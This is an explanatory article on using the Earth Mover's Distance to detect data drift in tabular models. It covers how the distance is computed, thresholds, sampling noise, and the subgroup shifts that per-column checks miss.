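# Earth Mover's Distance as a drift measure for tabular data, and the subgroup shifts it can miss

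## Data drift and the practice of checking one feature at a time

Data drift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data the model receives later. For example, a lender fits a model to past loans and uses it to score new applicants. The applicants may then change because a branch opens in another town, wages rise, or an advertising campaign brings in students. The model stays the same, so its predictions may get worse without any error message. Teams therefore compare new data with old, usually on a schedule and often one column at a time. A standard measure of the difference in a column is the Earth Mover's Distance, or Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that the values in one sample must be moved to match the other.

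### Tables, labels and shifted data

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a loan application or a hospital stay, and each column records one attribute of that case. The columns a model takes as input are its features, and the column it predicts is the label, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Training fits the model to rows that already have labels so that it can predict the labels of rows that do not have them yet.

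A trained model reproduces patterns in its training data, and these may work poorly on other data. The training data may include too few cases of some kind. If a lender's training data has only forty applicants under 25 and the model then has to score four thousand of them, it will mostly be extrapolating from older people. Overall accuracy can also fall when the mix of cases changes, even if the model is as accurate as before on each kind of case. Suppose it is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 93.5% when one applicant in ten is self-employed, but 87.5% when half are.

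Shifts differ widely in how much they reduce a model's performance. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, a recent type pre-trained on many tables so that it can predict on a new one without further fitting. They compared each model's ROC-AUC on rows like the training rows with its ROC-AUC on rows from a different population. ROC-AUC is 1 when a model ranks every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 when its ranking is no better than chance. The reported losses ranged from 0.003, for predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on other regions, to 0.060, for predicting children's blood lead levels when household poverty divided the training rows from the test rows. Some models scored slightly higher on the shifted rows, so a shift in the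 data does not by itself establish a loss of accuracy.

### Changes in the features and changes in the outcome

Write X for the features and Y for the label. The probability of any combination of the two splits into a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Here P(X) describes which kinds of applicants turn up, and P(Y | X) describes how likely an applicant with given features is to repay. Statisticians call a change in P(X) a covariate shift if P(Y | X) stays fixed ("covariate" means a feature). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming covariate shift where the features cause the label. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in P(Y | X) an outcome shift, though much of the literature calls it concept drift.

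Both kinds of shift occur in credit scoring. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example of outcome shift in which a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy makes a 40-year-old on the same income a worse risk than before. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to one toolkit's drift detectors, adds a category for changes in how common each label is. It also notes that real events often involve several types of shift at once, so shifts of a single type are probably rare.

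A team that monitors only the feature columns can detect changes in P(X) but not in P(Y | X). If repayment habits change while the same sorts of people keep applying, the distribution of the features stays the same, so no comparison of feature columns will detect the change.

### Why teams monitor the inputs

The direct way to find out whether a model still works is to compare its predictions with what happened. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a non-binding document that the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, calls this outcomes analysis. It also describes ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model still performs as expected when clients, market conditions or the relevance of the data may have changed.

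Outcome labels arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, where a label may have to wait for a dispute or an investigation to end, and at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender does not learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) rightly treats missing labels separately from late ones. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to the label, the team's estimate of accuracy is only out of date. If labels are missing because of the model's own decisions, the estimate can be biased, and waiting longer will not correct it.

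*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how late labels delay the detection of a drop in performance. In a simulation of mental-health prediction, the model's precision (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm was set to go off when precision dropped more than 5% from its baseline. With instant labels, it went off shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps of the simulation, and with the delays of months or years that are realistic for such outcomes, it never went off before the simulation ended. None of the monitors on the model's inputs gave a reliable signal.

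Still, many teams monitor features because they are available as soon as an application comes in. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that feature drift was among the most frequently monitored properties, while concept drift appeared in only two sources. That count probably overstates the neglect of concept drift, because many sources track predictive performance, which can expose an outcome shift once labels exist. Performance can't be tracked before then, and when Solozobov injected pure outcome shifts into a dataset of 1.37 million loans, the readings of the monitors that worked without labels did not change at all.

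### From two samples to an alarm

A per-feature monitor compares two sets of rows. The reference sample is the data the team treats as normal, usually all or part of the training set. The current sample is the test or production data. Drift, in the strict sense, is a change between the distributions the two samples come from. A small difference between the samples does not necessarily mean drift, because even samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance.

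Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes the usual cycle on a commercial platform. At every scheduled run, the software takes each monitored column separately and computes a distance or a test statistic between its distribution in the training data and the distribution of its latest production values. The software notifies the user if the result exceeds a threshold the user has set. For numerical features such as age or income, one of the available distances is a normalised version of the Earth Mover's Distance.

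Much of the judgement in measuring drift lies in choosing the samples. In one of Microsoft's examples, a monitor runs on 31 January with a seven-day window, so the current sample covers 24 to 31 January. The reference sample runs from 1 January until the current window opens, so the two don't overlap. Microsoft recommends training data as the reference for feature drift, but a team can choose recent production data instead. Comparing against the training data measures how far current applicants have moved from those the model was trained on, so slow changes add up. If the reference is last month's data, a slow change can go undetected in every comparison because the baseline moves with it.

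Much of the rest of the practice is convention. According to its documentation, the open-source monitoring tool Evidently AI by default computes a distance for each numerical or categorical column when the reference sample has more than 1,000 rows, and counts a distance of 0.1 or more as drift. A team can add a rule for the whole table, such as declaring drift when half of the columns have drifted, but then nine drifting columns out of twenty would not trigger a table-level alarm. The tool also filters out empty values before comparing columns, so a sudden rise in missing income values will go unnoticed unless the team tests for it separately. Microsoft suggests monitoring only the most important features when a model has many, which reduces computation and false alarms but leaves the other columns unchecked.

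Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond) and find that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still pick the metrics and investigate alarms. This reliance on people accounts for much of the appeal of one number per column. The number takes little compute, is easy to read, and shows which column to investigate after an alarm. There is less evidence on how well monitors work in production. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

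### Columns, rows and subgroups

A hypothetical lender has the two samples below, which contain different applicants. Each row represents a thousand applications with the same values, so chance has no real effect on the differences between the samples.

| Sample | Row | Age | Income (thousands a year) | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | R1 | 24 | 30 | North |
| Reference | R2 | 38 | 40 | North |
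| Reference | R3 | 52 | 50 | North |
| Reference | R4 | 31 | 40 | South |
| Reference | R5 | 45 | 50 | South |
| Reference | R6 | 59 | 60 | South |
| Current | C1 | 25 | 40 | North |
| Current | C2 | 38 | 50 | North |
| Current | C3 | 52 | 60 | North |
| Current | C4 | 31 | 30 | South |
| Current | C5 | 45 | 40 | South |
| Current | C6 | 60 | 50 | South |

The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution over all rows, ignoring every other feature. The marginal distributions of income and region are the same in both samples. Each sample has one income of 30, two of 40, two of 50 and one of 60, and three rows each for North and South. Two ages differ, with 24 becoming 25 and 59 becoming 60, which raises the average age by a third of a year. A per-feature monitor would return zero for income, zero for region and a value for age too small to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold.

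The joint distribution is the distribution of all features together, including how they depend on one another. Measuring it means counting whole rows. For example, northern applicants who earn 30 make up a sixth of the reference sample, but the current sample has none. The marginal distributions do not determine the joint one. In both samples, half of the applicants are northern and a sixth of all applicants earn 60, but those who earn 60 live in the South in the reference sample and in the North in the current one.

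A subgroup is the set of rows that meet a condition on one or more attributes, such as applicants from the North, or northern applicants under 40. In the North, incomes have gone from 30, 40 and 50 to 40, 50 and 60, raising the average by a quarter. In the South, the average has fallen by a fifth. The change is obvious when either region is checked alone.

The example is contrived, since real subgroups seldom offset each other so exactly, but the limitation it illustrates is general. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested drift detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, and they describe one-column tests as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes a related distinction between global covariate shift, which affects the entire population, and local covariate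 shift, which affects only certain subregions of it. One number per column, computed over all rows, is much better suited to detecting global shift.

Averages over all rows can mislead about a model's performance in the same way. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point drop may not matter clinically overall, but the drop within some subgroup may be large enough to harm those patients. Naveed and colleagues found that, in monitoring practice, subgroup-level detection gets less attention than distances between whole distributions.

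A column's drift score can be low even when that column has changed. *FMMO* (2026) describes a one-column detector that missed a subtle drift in age, although the drift raised the model's false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags. Low scores in every column support a weaker conclusion than that the applicants have not changed. The lender in the table has correct, low scores throughout, but its applicants have changed.

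## How the Earth Mover's Distance is computed for one feature

The same calculation gives the zero for the lender's income column and the small score for its age column. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) treats the reference sample as heaps of earth along a number line, one at each value, and the current sample as holes along the same line. The EMD is the least work needed to fill the holes, where moving one unit of earth one unit of distance counts as one unit of work. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) used this analogy in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* to compare the colours of photographs.

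### The transport problem

The earth stands for probability mass. Each sample has a total mass of 1, with an equal part at each row, so a sample of 500 rows has 1/500 at each row's value. Write xᵢ for the reference values and pᵢ for the mass at each of them, and yⱼ and qⱼ for the current values and their masses. A transport plan lists the amount fᵢⱼ that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ, for every pair of values. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

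EMD = min Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − yⱼ|

No fᵢⱼ may be negative, the amounts leaving xᵢ must add up to pᵢ, and the amounts arriving at yⱼ must add up to qⱼ. Since the total mass is 1, the cost of a plan equals the average distance the mass travels.

The definition takes a minimum because some plans move values farther than necessary. Suppose the reference incomes are 20 and 40 (thousand a year) and the current ones are 25 and 50. If we move 20 to 25 and 40 to 50, the average distance is 7.5. Moving 20 to 50 and 40 to 25 also produces the current incomes, but the average distance is 22.5. The EMD is the smaller average, 7.5.

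Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781. In his version, all the earth at one place must go to a single destination, and *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that such a plan may not exist. For example, two heaps can't fill three holes unless at least one splits. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 version, the one defined above, allows splitting. The name "Wasserstein" comes from Leonid Vaserstein, who treated the quantity as a distance between probability distributions in 1969. Peleg, Werman and Rom brought the transport problem into computer vision in 1989 to compare greyscale images. Rubner and colleagues later popularised the name "Earth Mover's Distance", which they say Stolfi suggested.

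### Why one feature is easy

In general, finding the plan with the smallest total of mass times distance means solving an optimisation problem over every pair of values. For values on a line, a shortcut uses the cumulative distribution functions of the two samples, F and G. F(x) is the share of reference rows with a value of x or less, and G(x) is the same share in the current sample. Both functions rise from 0 to 1 as x increases.

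Suppose that half of the reference applicants are 45 or younger, but only 40% of the current ones are. Any plan must then carry at least 10% of the mass past the age of 45. The same reasoning applies at every age x, where at least |F(x) − G(x)| of the mass has to pass. Adding these amounts up along the line gives a minimum cost that no plan can beat. A plan that keeps the mass in order, with the lowest values going to the lowest and the highest to the highest, achieves this minimum because it never carries mass past the same point in both directions. The EMD is therefore the area between the two curves:

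EMD = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, uses this argument to prove a more general result for tree-shaped networks, of which a line is the simplest case. *Surrogate-Assisted Framework for SI-Compliant Interconnect Design Optimization Using the Earth Mover's Distance* (2026) credits Vallender with an explicit proof for the line in 1974. Drift monitors use the same formula. For example, *Univariate Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the open-source monitoring tool NannyML, defines the distance for a feature as the area between its reference and current curves.

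One can also slice the area horizontally instead of vertically. Write F⁻¹(t) for the quantile at level t, the smallest value that at least a share t of the reference rows do not exceed, so that F⁻¹(0.5) is a median. Then

EMD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t)| dt

The EMD is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. It compares the two medians, the two 90th percentiles, and so on for every quantile level.

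### Sort, pair and average

When the two samples have the same number of rows, the quantile formula becomes a short procedure:

1. Sort each sample from lowest to highest.
2. Pair the lowest reference value with the lowest current value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Average the absolute gaps within the pairs.

Here are the steps for four reference ages and four current ages.

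| Rank | Reference age | Current age | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| 4 | 55 | 60 | 5 |

The gaps add up to 14, so the EMD is 14/4 = 3.5 years. The area formula gives the same result. The two cumulative curves differ by 0.25 between 22 and 25, between 41 and 47, and between 55 and 60, and coincide everywhere else, so the area between them is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 years.

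The mean age also rises by 3.5 years, from 37 to 40.5. The two figures match because no age in the table moves down. If the reference values are instead 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the current values are 15, 30, 40 and 55, both means are 35, but the gaps are 5, 0, 0 and 5, so the EMD is 2.5. The fall in the lowest value and the equal rise in the highest cancel in the mean but not in an average of absolute gaps.

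Rubner and colleagues prove that the difference in means cannot exceed the EMD, and they use this bound as a first check to rule out distant images without the full calculation. A drift monitor can do the same, because if the means differ by more than the alarm threshold, the EMD must also exceed it. If the means are equal, as in the second example, the EMD may still exceed the threshold.

Pairing values in sorted order is optimal because, when the smaller of two values is sent to the larger destination, swapping the destinations never increases the total distance. Suppose a plan for the ages above sends 22 to 30 and 30 to 25, a total of 8 + 5 = 13 years. Swapping the destinations gives 22 to 25 and 30 to 30, a total of 3 years. Repeating such swaps turns any pairing into the sorted one. Some swaps leave the total unchanged. For example, moving 20 to 30 and 30 to 40 gives the same total as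 moving 20 to 40 and leaving 30 in place. More than one plan may therefore achieve the EMD, although the EMD itself always has a single value.

The calculation pairs incomes by their sorted order and ignores region and every other column. In the lender's table, it pairs R1's 30 with C4's 30, although R1 is a northern applicant and C4 a southern one.

### Samples of different sizes

A training set usually has more rows than a week of production data, so the values can't be paired one to one. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) gives a formula for the case where one sample's size is a whole multiple of the other's. It still needs only the sorted values, and it is equivalent to repeating each value of the smaller sample. With 8,000 reference rows and 2,000 current ones, each current value would count four times.

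Other sizes require splitting some of the mass. Suppose the reference incomes are 20 and 40, each with mass 1/2, and the current ones are 20, 30 and 50, each with mass 1/3. Start from the lowest values and move as much as possible at each step:

- The heap at 20 fills the hole at 20, which takes 1/3 and costs nothing.
- The remaining 1/6 at 20 goes to 30, a distance of 10.
- The heap at 40 supplies the 1/6 still missing at 30, again a distance of 10.
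- The remaining 1/3 at 40 goes to 50, also a distance of 10.

The EMD is 10/6 + 10/6 + 10/3, or about 6.67 thousand a year. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* calls this procedure the north-west corner rule and shows that it produces the same plan as matching quantiles. The procedure takes at most m + n − 1 moves for samples of m and n rows.

Sorting takes almost all of the computing time. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the running time as on the order of n log n for sorting n values, against n³ log n for a general transport problem. For a million rows, that is about 2 × 10⁷ steps against 2 × 10¹⁹, ignoring constant factors. The one-dimensional method also uses less memory because it doesn't store the distance between every pair of values, which would take a table of a trillion entries for two samples of a million rows. This efficiency is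 a large part of why monitors can compare hundreds of columns on a schedule. Sorting has no equivalent for several features at once, so joint comparisons need other methods.

### What the number means

The EMD has the same units as the feature, such as years for age or thousands a year for income. Partly for this reason, *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari, 2025) uses it to compare distributions of temperature, rainfall and wind. If every value moves by the same amount δ, the EMD is |δ|. In an example from the documentation of SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a standard Python function for computing the EMD, the values 0, 1 and 3 each move by 5 to become 5, 6 and 8, and the function returns 5.0.

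The EMD depends on the feature's units. An income shift of 2 when income is measured in thousands of dollars becomes 2,000 when it is measured in dollars, and neither figure is comparable with an age shift of 2 years. Monitors therefore commonly divide the EMD by the feature's standard deviation in the reference sample.

Each unit of mass contributes in proportion to the distance it moves, so a small move by many rows can count as much as a large move by a few, as Bouabid and colleagues point out. For example, the EMD for age is 1 if every applicant is one year older, and also if 5% of applicants are 20 years older and the rest are unchanged. The number alone can't distinguish these cases, but a plot of the two cumulative curves would show the difference.

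The EMD is also a metric in the mathematical sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If February's ages are 1 year from the training data and March's are 1 year from February's, then March's are at most 2 years from the training data, and could be 0 years from it if the ages shifted back in March. The sum of the month-to-month distances is therefore only an upper limit on the total drift.

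### Extreme values and Wasserstein-2

A single row can dominate the EMD because there is no limit on how far its value can move. Suppose two samples of 1,000 annual incomes are identical except that someone has entered one income of 50,000 as 50,000,000. That row has a mass of 1/1,000 but moves 49,950,000, so the EMD is 49,950. Raising every applicant's income by 49,950 would give the same EMD.

Rubner and colleagues limit this effect by changing the cost of a move. Their cost for colours levels off at 1 as the distance grows, so a few very different colours can't outweigh everything else. On a number line, a cost that levels off makes the sorting shortcut unreliable. With their formula and a scale of 1, the cost of a move of length d is 1 − e⁻ᵈ. Moving 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 then has a total cost of 1.26, while moving 0 to 2 and leaving 1 in place has a total cost of 0.86, so the sorted pairing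 no longer has the lowest cost. A simpler remedy is to cap the values before comparing them, for instance by treating every income above 500 thousand as 500 thousand. This keeps the shortcut but hides any change above the cap.

Wasserstein-2, a related distance, is more sensitive to extreme values. It squares each gap between matching quantiles, averages the squares and takes the square root:

W₂ = √( ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt )

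For Wasserstein-2, the sorted pairing is still optimal, but the area between the cumulative curves no longer gives the distance. For the ages above, the squared gaps are 9, 0, 36 and 25, which average 17.5, so Wasserstein-2 is √17.5, or about 4.2 years, against an EMD of 3.5. The two distances are equal when all the gaps are the same size, and Wasserstein-2 is larger otherwise. Peyré gives an example in which a share 1/n of the mass moves a distance n. The EMD is 1 for every n, but Wasserstein-2 is √n. With n = 100, one row in a hundred moves by 100, and the two distances are 1 and 10. Software often labels either one "Wasserstein distance", so teams should check which one a tool computes before reusing a threshold.

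### Bins and ordered categories

Some systems store only a histogram of each feature, to save space or protect privacy. The distance is then the absolute difference between the two cumulative shares at each bin, counted from the lowest bin, summed over all bins and multiplied by the bin width. SciPy's function accepts such data as values with counts. In one of its examples, the first sample has three rows with the value 0 and one row with the value 1, and the second sample has two rows with each value. A quarter of the mass has to move one unit, so the distance is 0.25.

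Replacing each value with the centre of its bin moves it by at most half a bin width, so the EMD between two binned samples can be wrong by up to a full bin width. With ten-year age bins, a change from 32 to 34 doesn't register, while a change from 39 to 41 counts as ten years. Rubner and colleagues encountered a similar problem when searching for photographs of brown horses. With coarse colour bins, two measures that compare each bin only with its counterpart did better than the EMD on histograms, but with finer bins the EMD did better than all the other measures. They attribute its weaker result to the large distances between the centres of coarse bins.

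Ordered categories, such as school grades, work like bins, except that someone has to choose the distances between them. Bourn and Willenbring (2019), in *Expected Value of the One-Dimensional Earth Mover's Distance*, place the grades A, B, C, D and F each one step from the next and compare classes of 30 students, two of which are shown below.

| | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class X | 0 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
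| Class Y | 12 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Running difference (X − Y) | −12 | 5 | 8 | −1 | 0 |

The absolute running differences add up to 26 grade steps, or 0.87 of a grade per student. Both classes average 2.5 on the usual four-point scale. A third class with the same average is 10 steps from X and 26 from Y.

The even spacing is a convention. The EMD is also common in work on t-closeness, a privacy rule that limits how far a sensitive attribute's distribution in a group of records may differ from its distribution in the whole table. *t-Closeness through Microaggregation* (2015) ranks the m possible values and sets the distance between ranks i and j to |i − j|/(m − 1), so the largest possible distance is 1. On this scale, classes X and Y are 0.87/4, or about 0.22, apart. *A Tutorial on Computing t-Closeness* (2019) also uses even spacing, including for numerical values. For its example values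 of 14, 27, 88 and 101, the distance from 27 to 88 is therefore the same as from 14 to 27. Ranking reduces the effect of extreme values, but the result is no longer in the feature's own units.

### Unordered categories

Regions and occupations have no natural order, so there is no line to move along. The transport definition still applies once the team has chosen a cost for each pair of categories. The simplest choice is a cost of 1 for any change of category. *Review of Different Privacy Preserving Techniques in PPDP* (2018) gives the resulting formula:

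EMD = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For a categorical feature, the Earth Mover's Distance is the smallest share of rows that would have to change category to make the two samples match. If the shares of North, South and East go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is 0.10.

A common mistake is to number the categories and treat the numbers as measurements. With North as 0, South as 1 and East as 2, the same change gives a distance of 0.20, because a tenth of the rows moves two units. With East as 1 and South as 2, the distance is 0.10. The applicants are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the numbering.

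When some categories are closer than others, it makes sense to set different distances between them. For instance, a lender might regard a move between two towns in one region as smaller than a move between regions. Peyré's tree formula is quick to compute for this case. In the tree, links of length ½ join each town to its region and each region to the country. The Earth Mover's Distance is the sum, over all links, of the link's length times the absolute change in the share of applicants below it. If a tenth of the applicants move to another town in the same region, the distance is 0.10. If they move to a town in another region, it is 0.20. The link lengths are a judgement about the business, and data on the applicants' towns cannot show that they are right. Some tools, such as NannyML, do not require this choice. NannyML lists the Wasserstein distance only for continuous features and provides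 other measures for categorical ones.

### Missing values

A missing income has no position on the number line, so the analyst must decide how to handle it before computing the distance. This choice can affect the distance more than the drift itself does. For example, the reference incomes might be 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the current sample might have 20, 30, 40 and one missing value.

| Treatment of the missing income | EMD (thousands a year) |
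|---|---|
| Drop the row and give the other three a mass of 1/3 each | 5 |
| Fill in the reference median, 35 | 3.75 |
| Fill in 0 | 12.5 |
| Fill in −999, a common code for "missing" | 262.25 |
| Keep a mass of 1/4 per row and leave the surplus reference mass unmatched | 0 |

If the fourth applicant actually earns 50, the true distance is zero, and the first four results reflect only the treatment. The last row uses the partial matching that Rubner and colleagues designed for images in which one object hides part of another. It leaves out whatever mass in the larger sample is hardest to match, and that mass adds nothing to the distance. This suits a partly hidden object, but in a drift monitor it would conceal a real change if high earners had stopped applying or stating their incomes. Software that takes raw counts should therefore rescale both samples to a total mass of 1.

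Dropping the empty rows is usually the most sensible of these treatments because it adds no invented values. The team then has to monitor the share of missing values separately, as with Evidently AI's filter.

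## Scaling, thresholds and sampling noise in drift alarms

Once a monitor has a distance for every column, the team needs a rule for which distances set off an alarm.

### The normalised distance and the 0.1 cut-off

To use one cut-off for columns in different units, monitors usually divide the EMD by the feature's standard deviation in the reference sample, which gives the normalised EMD. Multiplying every value by a positive constant multiplies the EMD by the same constant (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*). The standard deviation changes in the same way, so the ratio does not depend on the units. In the lender's table, the EMD for age is 0.33 years and the reference ages have a standard deviation of about 12 years, so the normalised EMD is 0.028.

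The most common cut-off is 0.1, the default in Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*. Evidently AI's *Which test is the best?* (2022) explains the normalised EMD as the average number of standard deviations that each value has to move to match the other sample. For the lender's ages, 0.1 is about 1.2 years. Quite different changes produce a normalised EMD of 0.1:

- Every value rises by 0.1 standard deviations.
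- One value in twenty rises by two standard deviations and the others stay the same.
- The spread of a normally distributed feature grows or shrinks by 12.5% and its mean stays the same.

If the mean of a normally distributed feature rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the old and new curves overlap by 96%, so the change is hard to see on a plot. But the share of cases more than two standard deviations above the old mean rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

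Evidently AI's threshold of 0.1 is a convention, not a measurement of when models start to fail. Other tools' documentation suggests quite different standards for small drift. tab-right's *Drift Detection*, the guide to a Python package that uses the EMD by default for numerical features, illustrates "slight", "moderate" and "severe" drift with normal distributions. By the quantile formula, these have normalised EMDs of 0.20, 0.51 and 2.0 from the reference distribution, so the "slight" example is at twice Evidently AI's threshold.

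Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide drift, because extreme values inflate the divisor. Suppose 1,000 reference incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, and every applicant later earns 10,000 more. The normalised EMD is 0.5, which should clearly raise an alarm. If one of the reference incomes is a mistyped 50,000,000, the standard deviation rises to about 1.6 million, and the same rise in incomes gives a normalised EMD below 0.04. One bad entry in the reference sample can suppress a column's alarms until someone corrects it. A column with a single constant value has a standard deviation of zero, so it needs a separate rule.

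### Why two samples differ without drift

Suppose half of all potential applicants own a home, and a column records owners as 1 and everyone else as 0. Two random samples of 100 applicants will rarely contain exactly the same number of owners. If one has 53 and the other 47, the EMD is 0.06, even though the pool of potential applicants hasn't changed. Over many such pairs, the EMD averages about 0.056. The average is above zero because the EMD is never negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

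The same reasoning gives a formula for any numerical feature. Let F be the cumulative distribution function that both samples come from, and let the samples have n and m rows. At a given value x, the share of reference rows at or below x varies around F(x) with a variance of F(x)(1 − F(x))/n. The current share has a variance of F(x)(1 − F(x))/m. The variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two, or F(x)(1 − F(x)) · (n + m)/(nm). In large samples this difference is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, where π is the circle constant. The EMD is the area between the two cumulative curves, so adding up over all x gives the expected distance without drift:

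expected EMD ≈ √(2/π) · ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx · √((n + m)/(nm))

The rigorous theory starts with the distance between one sample and the distribution it comes from. Del Barrio, Giné and Matrán (1999) study its large-sample behaviour in *Central Limit Theorems for the Wasserstein Distance*. Bobkov and Ledoux (2020) give the limiting average, with the same integral and the same √(2/π), in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances*. The factor for two samples appears in the limit theorems of Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*.

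For a normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1, the integral is about 1.615. If both samples have n rows, the expected normalised EMD is therefore about 1.82/√n.

| Rows in each sample | Expected normalised EMD without drift |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 330 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

With about 330 rows in each sample, the average distance between two samples from the same distribution is at the usual threshold. Halving that distance takes four times as many rows.

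Using a large training set as the reference sample reduces the noise only modestly, because most of the noise comes from the smaller sample. Even with an unlimited reference sample, sampling noise in m current rows produces an expected distance of 1.29/√m. With 1,000 current rows, increasing the reference sample from 1,000 rows to a million lowers the expected distance from 0.058 to 0.041.

The constant is 1.82 for normal features, 1.77 for exponential features, 1.53 for uniform features and 1.13 for yes/no features coded as 0 and 1. A single threshold therefore gives different columns somewhat different false alarm rates, even when they have the same number of rows.

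The formula fails for very heavy tails. Bobkov and Ledoux prove that the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n only if the integral is finite. One of their counterexamples is a Pareto-like distribution in which the share of values above x falls in proportion to x^(−β), with β between 1 and 2. With β = 1.5, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as many rows instead of four. Such a distribution also has an infinite standard deviation, which makes the normalised EMD unstable. Capping the values makes the integral finite.

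The formula also requires independent rows. If every customer appears four times with the same income, 1,000 rows contain only 250 independent incomes, and the noise doubles. Data with many repeat customers will produce more false alarms than you would expect from the table.

When there is real drift, sampling noise still affects the measured EMD, which is on average at least as large as the true EMD. This is because the average absolute gap between the sample curves at each x is at least as large as the true gap. Evidently AI's 2022 comparison found results consistent with this. For each sample size from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, the company drew pairs of samples from three real columns, raised the current values by 0.5% of the column's mean, and repeated the comparison 100 times. The distance overstated the change in small samples and stabilized above about 100,000 rows.

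Subtracting the expected noise from every reading would understate large shifts. If a normally distributed feature rises by one standard deviation, samples of 100 rows give an average distance close to 1, not 1.18. Nearly all the current quantiles are above the reference ones, so chance errors up and down mostly cancel.

### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to explain, and it lets a team set how large a change must be to matter. A team that chooses 0.1 has decided that smaller changes aren't worth investigating, even when it is certain they are real. This works well in large samples, where the noise is far below 0.1.

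In small samples, many alarms will be false, more than the average noise suggests. The EMD is never smaller than the difference in means, so it exceeds 0.1 whenever the two sample means are more than 0.1 standard deviations apart. This happens by chance in about 2.5% of comparisons with 1,000 rows in each sample, and in about 5% with 770 rows. These are minimum rates, because differences in shape add to the distance.

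Evidently AI's default settings offer partial protection, because the tool uses a significance test instead of the EMD when the reference sample is small. This rule does not depend on the size of the current sample. If the reference sample has 50,000 rows and a quiet week brings in only 150 applicants, the expected distance for a normally distributed feature without drift is 0.105, which is above the threshold.

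Evidently AI's *Deep dive into data drift detection* recommends starting with a threshold of 0.1 and adjusting it after seeing false alarms. A team can also test settings on data from a stable period and data with known or simulated drift, then choose those that catch the drift with the fewest false alarms. This second approach is better when the historical data exists, since it shows the noise before the monitor goes live. The stable data should come in batches of the size used in production, because a threshold that looks safe on monthly batches may be much too low for daily ones.

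### Ratios to a baseline

Another approach is to measure the noise and set the alarm relative to it. DataEval has a detector that computes a baseline for each feature, which is the EMD between a training set and a validation set from the same distribution. The detector then computes the EMD between the training set and the new data, divides it by the baseline, and reports drift if the ratio is above 1.4 by default. Both distances have the same units, so they don't need to be divided by the standard deviation.

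Unlike a fixed threshold, the ratio adapts to the shape of each column. But its baseline comes from a single pair of random samples, so the baseline is noisy. If the validation set and the new data have the same number of rows and there is no drift, half the time the ratio will be above 1, and ratios above 1.4 will not be rare. If the validation set happens to match the training set unusually well, the detector will be oversensitive for as long as that baseline is used.

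Unequal sample sizes add to the problem. The code example in DataEval's documentation has 200 training rows, 100 validation rows and 50 test rows. The test values are all zero, so the drift is real. But even without drift, the expected distance for 50 rows would be 1.29 times the expected baseline under the noise formula, which leaves little room below the 1.4 threshold. The validation set should have about as many rows as each later batch.

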